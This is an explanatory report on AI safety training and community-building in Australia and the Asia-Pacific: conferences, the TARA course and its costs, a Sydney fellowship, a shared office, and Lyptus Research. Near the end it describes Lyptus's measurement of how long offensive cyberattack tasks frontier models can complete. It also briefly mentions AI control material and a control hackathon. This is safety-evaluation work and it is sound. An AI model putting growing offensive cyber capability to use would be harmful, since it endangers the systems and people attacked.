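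Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the federal industry department, opened the Australian AI Safety Forum. A press release issued on the first day, reprinted by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *Experts Converge on Sydney to Tackle AI Safety Challenges* (2024), reported almost 100 attendees. The first day had talks and panels for everyone, including introductions to technical safety and governance, and the second had parallel workshops. Meister's *Reflections on the Inaugural Australian AI Safety Forum* describes much discussion of Australia's role as a middle power that might mediate between the United States and China.

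*Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, the event's call for applicants, invited students and early-career people as well as lawyers, policymakers and security specialists. A newcomer could therefore meet officials and academics who would be unlikely to attend a pub meetup. This matters most for people interested in policy, because government is one of the few possible employers in the region.

Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* advertised the second Forum, which the industry department sponsored, for 7–8 July at the same university. The organisers again said that attendees didn't need to be technical researchers. But the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026* lists a ticket price of A$595, nearly three times the suggested donation for EAGx. An employer might pay that for a policy adviser, but a student would need a concession or a grant.

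Sydney was also due to host NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, from 6 December 2026, according to AIhub's *Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026). Gradient Institute and the safety research group FAR.AI planned an event that week on testing advanced models. Local people could meet visiting researchers without flying to California or London.

### Has a conference changed anyone's career?

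Fodor and Tidmarsh made the most careful attempt to measure how an EAGx affects its attendees. They surveyed attendees shortly before the 2023 Melbourne conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of a control group who had some contact with effective altruism but didn't attend. They estimated the conference's effect by subtracting the control group's average change from the attendees' average change.

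Fodor and Tidmarsh used 20 numerical measures, including how many events people had attended, how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour, and how much priority they gave to AI risk. They also asked how recently people had applied for a grant or a job at an effective altruism organisation. The only statistically significant effect they found was on donations. They suspected that even this was spurious, because a few large donors in the control group seemed to give once a year, around June, and the follow-up covered only the months after that.

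The result should lower confidence that an EAGx has a large effect on the average attendee, but it can't rule out a useful one. Only 78 people completed both surveys, about half of them attendees. Using a tool by Willem Sleegers, a commenter estimated that a sample this size had about a 23% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points, and that raising the chance to 80% would take around 200 people in each group. A 0.2-point shift is roughly what would happen if one person in five moved up a step on the survey's scales. The two groups also differed from the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 in the control group, and had applied for jobs there more recently.

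More importantly for careers, none of the numerical questions covered job changes. Fodor and Tidmarsh also asked respondents to describe their plans for improving the world, but found no clear pattern in the answers. A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team replied that the conferences aim mainly at concrete changes, such as finding a new role or collaborator, and that much of their value may come from a few people, a possibility Fodor and Tidmarsh had acknowledged. If one attendee in ten made a major change, their sample would have included about four such people.

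Follow-up surveys after the 2022 EAGx conferences fit this explanation. Three outcomes from the Australian event stood out, while the rest were good but unremarkable. One attendee of the Singapore event said it led to a grant for alignment research and gave them the courage to apply to MATS, which accepted them. Another person, commenting on *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, wrote that a first EAGx had "dramatically changed" their career and led to a job in community building. These people are better placed than anyone to say what influenced them, but they can't know what they would have done without the conferences.

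Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested a better test, in which organisers would randomly admit half of about 60 borderline applicants and follow up with both halves. The Australian conference is too small for this, since it turned down only 44 people in 2023. Larger EAGx events could do it, but the test would provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who would get in anyway.

There is less evidence about the AI safety events. The unconference survey measured what people thought of the day, and the University of Sydney's *Australian AI Safety Forum* mentions new connections but not how many there were or what came of them. TARA may be the clearest result of the region's conferences, since conversations at them helped persuade Kidd to fund it.

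## How does the part-time course TARA work, and what does it cost?

Kyriacos planned TARA around the obstacles local people said they faced. In May 2024, AISANZ interviewed 21 people it considered promising technical talent in Australia and New Zealand, then surveyed them on how much each obstacle was holding them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the launch proposal, Kyriacos wrote that TARA would address five of their top ten obstacles.

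### Why a weekend course?

*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk* reports average scores for 21 technical respondents, apparently the same group. The table lists their ten biggest obstacles. The last column is inferred from TARA's design and is not Kyriacos's own list of five.

| Obstacle | Average score | Could a weekend course help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 | Partly |
| Lack of well-paid local jobs | 2.81 | No |
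| Not knowing how much more they need to learn | 2.55 | Yes |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.50 | Yes |
| Difficulty making and following a career plan | 2.50 | Partly |
| Lack of good local training | 2.33 | Yes |
| Difficulty finding their way around funding | 2.30 | No |
| Not knowing where their skills are most useful | 2.25 | Partly |
| Lack of local networks | 2.15 | Yes |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.10 | Yes |

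A course can do little about the top two. Teaching assistants can explain exercises, but they don't replace a mentor, who is usually an experienced researcher guiding someone's work for months. Graduates who want a well-paid local job will still find few employers.

The survey supports local training more strongly than it supports the part-time format. Respondents gave financial limitations, such as having to take unpaid time off to study, an average score of 1.90, which ranked twelfth out of 15. This is surprising because lost wages are a major argument against spending a month at ARENA. Perhaps AISANZ mostly interviewed people who had already made some progress and missed those who had given up early for lack of money. The question also didn't mention childcare or employers who refuse leave.

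The survey had so few respondents that the exact order of the obstacles is not very reliable. If five people had rated the third obstacle in the table one step lower, it would have scored about the same as the sixth. The survey's author, who is not a trained social scientist or statistician, warned in *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk* that there would be errors.

Cost also influenced the organisers' choice of format. Kyriacos considered a residential bootcamp like ARENA, but estimated that flights and housing would multiply the budget by five to ten. A Saturday course needed only a room, lunch, computing credits and a teacher.

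### How the 2025 pilot ran

The organisers announced the course about seven weeks before it started. They received 46 applications and chose 21 people without interviews or coding tests. Kyriacos had planned for 25 participants in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, but the pilot ran only in Sydney and Melbourne.

About 46% of applicants therefore got in. ARENA is far more selective. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, received 571 applications and started with 27 people, or about 5% of applicants. The participants were listed as coming from Britain, the European Union, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, with none from Australia or New Zealand. This is only one round, but it fits the organisers' argument that ARENA is hard for local people to reach.

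Looser selection could admit engineers who would use the same skills to make AI more capable, a risk Kidd raised in a comment on Kyriacos's proposal. Kidd thought the organisers should select for applicants' values as well as their technical ability. In the pilot, the organisers had to judge both mainly from written applications. They later said they would consider interviews and coding assessments to help check coding ability and commitment.

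Each participant paid a bond of A$150. Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got A$165 back, and 19 of the 21 participants did. If the organisers kept the other two bonds, that A$300 slightly more than covered the A$285 they paid out in extra A$15 payments. The bond may have discouraged people from dropping out, but the pilot had no comparison group without a bond. It would also have put off some people who weren't serious, which is useful in a course where everyone needs a partner.

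The course ran from 1 March to 31 May 2025. On a typical Saturday, participants arrived at 9:30 am, listened to a one-hour lecture and then worked through coding exercises in pairs until 5 pm. In pair programming, one person writes the code while the other checks it, and they swap regularly. The teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, taught participants in both cities remotely. In *Apply to be a TA for TARA*, Kyriacos (2024) described the job as about ten hours a week, including all of Saturday and some time answering questions on Slack.

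Outside the Saturday sessions, participants studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week, not counting the project weeks. With the sessions, that came to nearly 11 hours a week, within the 10 to 15 that Kyriacos had asked for. A parent could take the course without spending nights away from home, but would have to give up most Saturdays for three months.

TARA's main argument for the part-time format is that professionals can keep their jobs, but only 45% of pilot participants were full-time professionals, according to its 2026 call for applicants. The others included students and academic researchers, for whom a part-time course can also be easier than a month in London for ARENA, especially if ARENA's dates fall mid-semester.

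### What participants learn

TARA uses ARENA's exercises with its permission and covers roughly one day of the ARENA curriculum each Saturday. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so the organisers shortened it to 14.

| Weeks | Topic | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Foundations | Neural networks and how to train them |
| 4–8 | Transformers and interpretability | Transformer design and methods for studying a model's internal workings |
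| 9–11 | Evaluations | Designing tests of what models can and will do |
| 12–14 | Project | Independent work with help from the teaching assistant |

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding them in layers. The multipliers are called weights. To train the network, a programmer measures how wrong its output is, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Participants practise this on small networks before moving on to language models.

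A transformer adds a component called attention. The model first splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Attention lets the model combine information from different tokens. In "the cat sat on its mat", for example, attention could carry information about "cat" forward to "its". After several layers, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Someone who has coded each of these parts has a much better idea of where to look when a model does something odd.

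Participants next study models that have already been trained. These are hard to interpret partly because a single number inside a model often plays a part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those concepts. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each nonzero number is more likely to stand for one recognisable concept.

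Evaluations involve less mathematics but are easy to do badly. To test whether a model will help with a dangerous task, for example, a participant has to decide what counts as help, write enough questions, and check that the model isn't refusing because it misinterpreted them. ARENA's version uses Inspect, a testing library made by UK AISI, and several TARA participants added tests to an Inspect collection for their projects.

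TARA's main omission was reinforcement learning, which the organisers cut for lack of time and several participants then asked for. ARENA, in London, asked participants in its eighth round how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. On average, they said 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, 2.6 for the foundations, 2.4 for interpretability and 1.3 for evaluations. These estimates suggest that teaching saves the most time on reinforcement learning and the least on evaluations, which TARA covered over three Saturdays.

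The estimates come from a different group of people, and ARENA had revised some of the material since TARA's pilot. There was also a case for keeping evaluations, because testing models is one of the institute's goals in Canberra and reinforcement learning is harder to fit into a few Saturdays. The 2026 course includes reinforcement learning again.

### Finding a board inside OthelloGPT

Participants were least confident about the week 8 material on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on the board game Othello.

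The researchers gave the model lists of moves and trained it to predict the next one. They didn't tell it the rules or show it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost every time. It might have done this by keeping track of the board, or by picking up patterns in the move lists without representing a board.

A linear probe is a simple way to find out. After each move in a game, the model's internal state is a list of several hundred numbers, called activations. For each square on the board, the probe uses these numbers to calculate three scores: one for empty, one for a disc belonging to the player about to move, and one for an opponent's disc. The option with the highest score is the probe's guess.

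Here is a toy version for one square, with only two activations, 2 and −1. The weights are invented for the example.

| Possible state | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 and 1 | (0 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −1 |
| Current player's disc | 1 and 0 | (1 × 2) + (0 × −1) = 2 |
| Opponent's disc | −1 and 0 | (−1 × 2) + (0 × −1) = −2 |

The probe predicts that the square holds the current player's disc. To find good weights, a programmer takes thousands of games, uses ordinary code to work out the true board after each move, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. The programmer then tests the probe on games it wasn't trained on. If it still gets nearly every square right, the activations contain a description of the board.

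A probe's success is good evidence that the model represents the board only if the probe is simple, because a large neural network might compute the board from traces of the moves, whereas a linear probe can only add up weighted values already in the model. A linear probe reads OthelloGPT's board well when it is trained to label discs as the current player's or the opponent's, but poorly when it is trained to label them as black or white. A participant who tried only the black and white labels could wrongly conclude that the model had no simple representation of the board.

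Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test that, a programmer changes the activations so that the probe reads one disc as belonging to the other player. If the model then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, its representation of the board is affecting its predictions. Researchers have found this effect in OthelloGPT.

Broeren, who took the pilot before joining TARA's staff, used the same approach on a chess model for a final project. Another participant was turning a project into a paper on using linear probes to remove knowledge of bioweapons from language models. The techniques used on board games also apply to safety problems, although language models have no equivalent of the Othello rules for determining the right answers.

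### What participants liked, and what went wrong

All 19 people who finished the course answered the final survey. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.43 out of 10. All were very or extremely satisfied with how the organisers managed the course, and 84% were as satisfied with the help they got with their projects. Fifteen were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before.

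The final survey didn't include the two people who left. If both had given the course 5 out of 10, the average would have fallen only to about 9.0. A bigger limitation is that nobody tested what participants had learned. In the weekly surveys, most were moderately to very confident that they could explain the key concepts to a newcomer, but people can misjudge this until they try.

TARA's 2026 call for applicants presents two results differently from TARA's original report. It states that 94% of participants would recommend the course, which looks like the average rating of 9.43 turned into a share of people. It also states that 89% became more motivated, but the original report has 15 out of 19, or 79%. These differences don't change the overall picture, but the original report is the better source.

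Pair programming caused some of the trouble. The organisers changed the pairs every week so participants would meet more people and see different ways of working, and they expected a mix of experience to help. But some participants didn't fully engage with their partner, and some felt slowed down by a skill gap. With about ten people in each city, there were few alternative partners.

ARENA has more experience with pairing but still hasn't solved this problem. Its participants fill in a two-minute form each day, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. Even so, pair programming divided opinion more than anything else in the program's eighth round, with many calling it the most valuable format. TARA could use a similar form, but it would get only one day's feedback a week instead of five.

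Participants also disagreed about the length. Seven of the 19 thought 14 weeks was about right, seven thought it was a little too long, and five thought it was a little too short. TARA concluded that the length was good. It may be the best compromise, but most participants would have preferred a shorter or longer course.

Some of the other problems should be easier to fix. The organisers thought they had rushed the preparation week and that participants needed clearer guidance on how long each exercise should take. They proposed removing the least useful exercises, arranging study sessions during the week and offering ready-made project ideas. The project ideas could help a lot, since participants have only three Saturdays for a project and might otherwise spend the first one choosing a question.

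ARENA's exercises also need frequent updating. By mid-2026, ARENA had added material on AI control and new interpretability methods, and participants were asking for lessons on programming with AI agents. One participant questioned whether interpretability still deserved so much time, given the industry's changing priorities. The same question applies to TARA, which spent five of its 11 teaching weeks on transformers and interpretability in 2025.

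### What the pilot cost

TARA cost A$18,880, less than its budget of A$22,856. That is A$899 for each of the 21 people who started, or A$994 for each of the 19 who finished. The organisers estimated that one more participant would cost about A$382, as long as they didn't need a second teaching assistant.

These figures imply a fixed cost of about A$10,870, and most of it was probably the teaching assistant's pay. Kyriacos advertised the job at A$70 an hour, so ten hours a week for 14 weeks would come to A$9,800. Larger classes spread that cost over more people:

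- 21 participants: A$10,870 + (21 × A$382) = about A$18,900, or A$899 each
- 26 participants: A$10,870 + (26 × A$382) = about A$20,800, or A$800 each

Teaching became more expensive in 2026. For the second round, TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or A$14,560 over 14 weeks. If each teacher taught 26 people, as TARA planned for the first round, teaching would cost A$560 per participant. Adding the pilot's other costs of A$382 per person brings the total to A$942, even with a bigger class than in 2025.

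None of these figures includes the organisers' pay. The pilot report originally gave A$899 as the cost per participant without mentioning this exclusion in its summary. After a reader named Jay commented, the organisers added a note that they had volunteered or been paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise be "much higher". They still thought TARA's format was 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, and explained that the pilot might look more than 20 times cheaper because of the unpaid work.

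A reader then asked what the cost would have been if everyone had been paid. The table gives a rough estimate based on the organisers' published figures. Kyriacos had budgeted US$3,380 for rooms (about A$5,200 at the exchange rate implied by the two versions of the budget), but the University of Sydney's Knowledge Hub and the Melbourne company Bellroy provided space for free. The largest unknown is the organisers' time, which is assumed to be 15 hours a week for 21 weeks, covering both preparation and the course, at the teaching assistant's rate of A$70 an hour.

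| | Total | Per participant | Per finisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | A$18,880 | A$899 | A$994 |
| With room hire | A$24,080 | A$1,147 | A$1,267 |
| With room hire and organisers' pay | A$46,130 | A$2,197 | A$2,428 |

The true figure could be well above or below A$2,200, because TARA didn't publish how many hours its organisers worked. Even at half the hours assumed here, organisers' pay would come to about A$11,000, more than the teaching assistant's. This matters most if someone tries to repeat the course without volunteers.

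*Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)*, a funding proposal for a similarly named course, requested at least US$15,304. That didn't include organisers' pay either, because one organiser already had a salary and the other was a volunteer.

### Is it really cheaper than ARENA?

ARENA has to pay for flights, housing and meals as well as teaching. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant to ARENA of £817,200, or about US$1 million. ARENA 5.0 had 28 participants, ARENA 6.0 had 27 and ARENA 7.0 had 29. If the grant covered exactly those three rounds, it came to about US$11,900 for each of the 84 participants, or roughly A$18,300 at the same exchange rate.

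That would make ARENA about 20 times as expensive as the pilot's reported A$899, or about eight times the A$2,200 estimate. Both ratios are in line with the organisers' claims. But ARENA's London course has 25 days of work, including projects, compared with TARA's 14, so using the A$2,200 estimate, ARENA costs closer to five times as much per day.

ARENA's budget may also include work that TARA gets for free, since ARENA's team in London writes and updates the exercises. Sharing them costs ARENA very little, but someone has to write them, so the two budgets aren't fully comparable.

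The research fellowships cost even more. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows a stipend of US$5,000 a month and US$8,000 a month for computing, which comes to about US$29,000 per person over ten weeks, before housing, meals, staff or mentors. Fellows spend this time doing research, so TARA could prepare people for MATS but couldn't replace it.

The courses' quality is harder to compare than their price. TARA claimed that its format keeps at least 70% of the quality of a full-time program, but didn't explain how it measured this. Participants in ARENA's eighth round rated their overall enjoyment 8.8 out of 10. TARA scored 9.43, but its participants answered a different question.

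London's clearest advantage is the people participants meet. Participants in the eighth round rated being in the LISA office at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they had learned most about the field over shared lunches and dinners. The round also had at least two guest speakers a week. TARA's organisers thought their course needed more of this and suggested research talks and introductions to organisations. A visiting researcher could speak to both cities by video, but participants wouldn't be able to talk with them over dinner.

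TARA and ARENA probably suit different people. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth round, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. Someone who can spare five weeks and has a good chance of getting in would learn more at ARENA. For a software engineer in Brisbane with a mortgage and no background in AI safety, TARA's Saturday classes are a much cheaper way to find out whether the work suits them.

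### From two cities to a regional program

AISANZ ran the pilot, but TARA had its own team by 2026. Kyriacos left AISANZ to direct TARA. For the first round, from 7 March to 13 June, the team targeted Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Taipei and Tokyo. Taipei was no longer on the list by the time the team had accepted about 75 people and was advertising the last nine places.

The organisers kept the remote teaching and expanded it. TARA's 2026 call for applicants describes a team of three or four teaching assistants, each responsible for about 26 people in two cities with similar time zones. The assistants could live anywhere if they were available during the Saturday sessions. A new city therefore doesn't need a local expert, who would be hard to find where there are few AI safety researchers.

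In July 2026, while recruiting for a second round, TARA reported a likelihood-to-recommend score of 90% and 95% satisfaction with its management, both slightly below the pilot's results. It also reported that 91% of participants were more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. TARA didn't give the number of respondents or say whether the figures included the round that had just ended. If they did, that larger round was nearly as popular as the pilot.

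The target cities for the second round were Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Auckland, Tokyo, Manila, Singapore, Taipei, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad. It is unclear which cities went on to host the course. TARA advertised for teachers who could work in Australian, New Zealand or Indian time zones, with applications due on 8 August, so it was at least preparing for courses in all three countries.

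TARA has said the format could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. With one assistant for every 26 people, that would require about 39 teaching posts a year, or roughly 20 in each of two rounds. TARA wants assistants who have completed most or all of ARENA's curriculum, but ARENA's fifth, sixth and seventh rounds had only 84 participants in total. Many of those people will have better-paid or full-time work, so TARA would probably need to recruit heavily from its own graduates.

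This growth has changed TARA's purpose. Kyriacos originally proposed it to build the Australian and New Zealand AI safety community. He planned for it to run once a year, recruit from AISANZ's careers conference and help supply staff for a future Australian AI safety institute. By 2026 it was recruiting across the Asia-Pacific and offering participants connections throughout the region.

Australians have probably gained places so far. If the 75 people accepted for the first 2026 round were spread evenly across the cities, about 37 were in the three Australian ones, compared with 21 in the pilot. Brisbane, which had no course in the pilot, got one. A second round each year also helps people who miss the first, and a larger organisation can afford staff whose main job is to improve the teaching.

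The more likely loss is attention. AISANZ no longer has its founding director, and TARA's staff have to divide their time among cities with different universities, employers and local groups. Finding venues in Manila or Delhi does little to help a graduate in Melbourne find a mentor. AISANZ can still help with that, but it now has to coordinate with a separate organisation to reach recent graduates.

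Smaller cities may also find it harder to get a course. In the original proposal, Kyriacos wrote that even two exceptional applicants in Adelaide, Perth, Wellington or Auckland could justify a local group, which would join the others online. The 2026 process instead selects cities by the number and strength of their applicants, so Auckland competes with much larger cities such as Tokyo and Delhi. Cost alone doesn't require this, because adding four people in Auckland to an existing class would take about A$1,500 at the pilot's marginal cost, if somebody lent them a room and the teaching assistant had time.

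## What do the Sydney fellowship and shared office add?

Someone who finishes TARA in Sydney can write the code but may have no project, mentor or colleagues, and most research fellowships that could provide them are in London or Berkeley. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship and SASS, the shared office, partly fill this gap. The fellowship brings a small group together over the university summer break to work out how they could contribute, and SASS gives people somewhere to work the rest of the year.

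### A first round in the middle of Omicron

Chris Leong ran the first fellowship in January and February 2022. The announcement, *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship*, offered people from Australia and New Zealand seven weeks in a WeWork office to pursue a project or learn new skills. Leong expected fellows to come in four days a week, or three if they had to support themselves. Up to two people from outside Sydney could get $1,000 each towards flights and housing.

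Leong had the idea late and couldn't postpone it without waiting a year for the next summer break. The Long-Term Future Fund also confirmed its support very late, partly because Leong had been reluctant to chase it by email, so the advertising was vague about money. Leong accepted all five applicants.

The fellowship began around the peak of the Omicron wave. Leong spent the first few weeks in isolation, which left his co-organiser, James Dao, with much more work than planned. New Zealanders had to quarantine when they returned home, and the only one who applied was going on to the United States. A plan to bring in experienced AI professionals by offering subsidised desks also failed. Nobody applied, and a friend who eventually agreed to take a desk stayed home to avoid the virus.

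The fellows used their time differently than Leong had expected. Leong most wanted two people to study the local AI safety community and find ways to improve it, but applicants who chose that option mostly did so because it was at the top of the list. Only one fellow ended up with a research project. The other four, two about to start doctorates and two considering a career change, spent the time deciding what to do next. That was probably a better use of seven weeks than a rushed research project, since a doctorate on the wrong topic can waste years.

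Leong sent the feedback survey a few weeks after the program ended and got few replies, so there is little evidence of the program's effects beyond Leong's own impressions. Leong thought most of the benefit came from two fellows who had been interested in AI safety but hadn't acted on it. Leong expected later rounds to make less difference if other local activities were already reaching the same people. By 2026 there were many more such activities, including TARA and AISANZ's monthly meetups.

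### What the 2026 fellows signed up for

The second round was online and, according to the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship's 2026 website, was "subjectively much less effective than the first". Leong held the third round in person again and organised it with Jack Payne, a machine-learning engineer who had taken TARA. Fellows met in person for seven weeks, from 10 January to 1 March, then had three weeks of remote help to finish their projects and plan their next steps.

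Leong had hoped to organise future rounds much earlier, but the main application deadline for 2026 was 7 December, only two days earlier in the year than the first round's.

Fellows had to attend on Saturdays from 10 am to 6 pm. They spent half an hour preparing for a two-hour discussion, then heard a speaker and had lunch together. After a half-hour mentoring session, they worked on their projects for the last three hours. They could also attend a second day during the week for readings, another speaker and more project work.

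The organisers estimated 5 to 10 hours of project work a week, plus about eight hours of other activities, including lunch, for a total of 91 to 126 hours over seven weeks. TARA takes about 150 hours over 14 weeks, and the first fellowship's four-day week would have come to more than 200. The lighter schedule made it easier to keep a job, which mattered because the fellowship provided no stipend or accommodation. An engineer already living in Sydney could probably manage without either, but someone from Auckland would have had to pay seven weeks' rent, even if the organisers covered the flight, as they said they might for top candidates.

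According to the website, the fellowship treats career progress as secondary, whereas most AI safety programs aim to speed up people's careers as much as possible. Its organisers wanted fellows to develop strategic judgement, meaning a sense of where AI is heading, which risks matter most and where their own skills would help. They tailored the six weekly discussions to the group instead of using a standard curriculum. They also warned off anyone who thought predicting technology was pointless, or who would be frustrated by long discussions about how to reason under uncertainty.

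There is a good argument for this approach, since most of the first group had needed time to choose a direction, and someone who rushes into the first available AI safety job may end up working on the wrong problem. But judgement is hard to observe, so a fellow who leaves with better judgement and no paper may have more trouble convincing MATS or an employer than one with a finished experiment. The project was meant to help by giving fellows a way to demonstrate their potential.

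The fellowship does less for people who mainly need a mentor. Lack of mentorship was the biggest obstacle in AISANZ's 2024 survey. The organisers scheduled half an hour a week for mentoring or research management, compared with at least an hour at MATS. They also expected applicants to know the basics of machine learning and the main arguments about AI risk, so a complete beginner would have been better off starting with BlueDot.

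The Sydney group ran at SASS. It is unclear how many fellows took part or what they produced, as there seems to be no public list of their projects. The organisers also planned a Melbourne group, to be led by Michael Kerrison of AISANZ, if enough strong candidates applied. There is no sign that it went ahead. The website says that three of the first five fellows now work in AI safety, with the caveat that this doesn't measure the fellowship's counterfactual impact.

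### From a university building to a mission hall

SASS grew out of the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH), which Yanni Kyriacos planned in late 2024 as a project of AISANZ. He planned to house it in an empty room in the Sydney Knowledge Hub, a University of Sydney building for companies that work with the university's researchers or commercialise their research. In a proposal for two months of initial funding, Kyriacos wrote that the Knowledge Hub wanted to spend about $100,000 fitting out the room and would cover half the running costs. AISANZ would pay US$31,002 a year for eight desks, meeting rooms and four bookings of a larger venue.

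Kyriacos planned to open with five invited organisations and then admit independent researchers, academics and people changing careers. Two of the five, Gradient Institute and the AI safety company Harmony Intelligence, were already tenants of the Knowledge Hub. Kyriacos wanted at least 30 members in the first year, and at least five joint projects or job changes that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

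According to Kyriacos's *Year 2 Funding Proposal*, SASH opened in March 2025. By June, an office with ten members was operating as SASS. Volunteers Hunter Jay and Zac Broeren now run it. Jay had helped guarantee the first fellowship's costs.

Nobody seems to have published the reason for the change, but the timing suggests money was at least part of it. The initial funding covered only March and April, Kyriacos was still waiting to hear from two larger funders, and the grant for Kyriacos's salary ended in May. Kyriacos was meant to lead the office and handle its applications, events and disputes, so losing that salary could have been as serious as losing the money for rent.

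SASS later moved into, or perhaps started in, Broad Church, a two-storey Gothic Revival mission hall in Chippendale. In *BROAD CHURCH*, the founder of the club that runs it calls it an "anti-member's club club" that doesn't select people by wealth or social standing. SASS has less formal access to university researchers there than Kyriacos had hoped for, and the space may also cost more. In SASS's mid-2026 grant application, Jay expected to spend about US$56,000 on office space over the next year for an average of eight occupied desks. That is US$7,000 per occupied desk, compared with about US$3,900 per available desk under the university's subsidised offer.

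The office had grown to 17 members by April 2026. Jay's budget assumed that more than 20 people would share those eight desks, so the average member would come in about two days a week. That is enough for people to get to know each other, although some members probably come almost every day and others hardly at all. Detailed tracking began only in the second quarter of 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the office became busier or just signed up more people.

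Members include staff from TARA, Harmony Intelligence, FAR.AI and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Several MATS alumni also work there, as do students and a few current or former engineers from the software company Atlassian who want to enter the field. This mix is probably the office's main advantage over a pub meetup, because an Atlassian engineer can sit near someone who already works in AI safety and ask a small question without arranging a call.

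SASS also hosts monthly meetups and visiting researchers. One member, Stephen Elliott, ran the Sydney edition of an AI control hackathon there, and Brayden McLean of Anthropic has visited to answer questions.

### Do shared offices produce new projects?

Ryan Kidd of MATS agreed to pay for SASH's first two months, arguing that shared offices had a strong record of this. Kidd gave two examples in a comment on Kyriacos's proposal. METR, which measures what AI models can do, had worked in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, and Apollo Research had come through the London office that MATS used. Jay makes a similar case for SASS, where members can get early feedback on an idea and find collaborators.

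Both examples are successes, so they are weak evidence about the average office. To know whether shared offices cause new organisations to form, one would also need to count the offices that produced none and the founders who started organisations without a shared office. Berkeley and London also had far more researchers and money nearby than Sydney does. Kidd, who knew of no dedicated AI safety research group at the University of Sydney, worried that the city might not have enough strong people or new organisations to fill the space.

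The best local test is Lyptus Research, a small group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Jay says that its founder, Sean Peters, and its two technical staff, Payne and Slava Chalnev, were all working independently at SASS before Lyptus existed. Jay claims only "some credit" for bringing them together, but has an interest in claiming even that much, since Jay was asking for money for SASS and sits on Lyptus's board.

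All three already had useful experience. According to Lyptus Research, Peters had spent 12 years as a software engineer and team lead in fields including radio astronomy, cancer research and cultivated meat. Payne had graduated in 2025 and completed TARA, SPAR and ARBOx, a course in Oxford. Chalnev had founded a startup, been through MATS and published research on how language models work internally.

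Peters also had the idea for Lyptus's first major project before the group existed. In July 2025, he published *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a solo study of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, which he described as a rough note written mainly for his own learning. By November he was extending it with Payne, as he announced in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025). Payne led the extension, built the testing software, managed the study of human experts and became first author of the resulting paper.

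The best case for the office's value is therefore the partnership between Peters and Payne, which turned a rough note into a much better study. They might have met without the office, since Payne had been involved with AISANZ for about 18 months by late 2025 and Peters was looking for feedback at AI safety events. Peters has credited two grants with paying for his change of career and leading to the creation of Lyptus Research. SASS probably made the collaboration easier and may have made it happen sooner, but it didn't supply the idea, the skills or most of the money.

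Jay thinks the office could do more at this early stage. The 2026 application proposed grants of A$1,000 a week for six weeks to help members start projects, and named Peters's first cyber study as a project that would have been a candidate. Jay argues that people who share an office with an applicant can judge their work better than a funder reading a form. That is plausible, though they may also find it harder to reject a friend's application.

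### How Lyptus measured hacking ability

Lyptus published its study, *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons*, in April 2026. It adapted a method that METR had developed for software engineering in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that would take an expert three hours.

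To find the horizon, researchers first establish how long each task takes a person, then run the model on all of them. They fit a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is always 50%. Suppose *h* is 3.2 hours and *b* is 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The model would then complete 33% of tasks that take a person 6.4 hours and 80% of tasks that take 48 minutes.

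*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's time-horizon method, relates it to item-response theory, which can estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. METR's method also uses the time people take on a task as a guide to its difficulty. This makes the result easy to understand, but the tasks that are hard for people and for models aren't always the same.

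Lyptus's larger study tried to fix several weaknesses in Peters's solo study. Peters had run each model only once per task and relied heavily on AI to help estimate how long tasks would take humans. All his longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Lyptus added two benchmarks based on real software vulnerabilities and recruited ten offensive security professionals, whose work helped calibrate the time estimates for the study's 291 tasks.

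Lyptus reported that the best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. GLM-5, the newest model in the study that anyone could download, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

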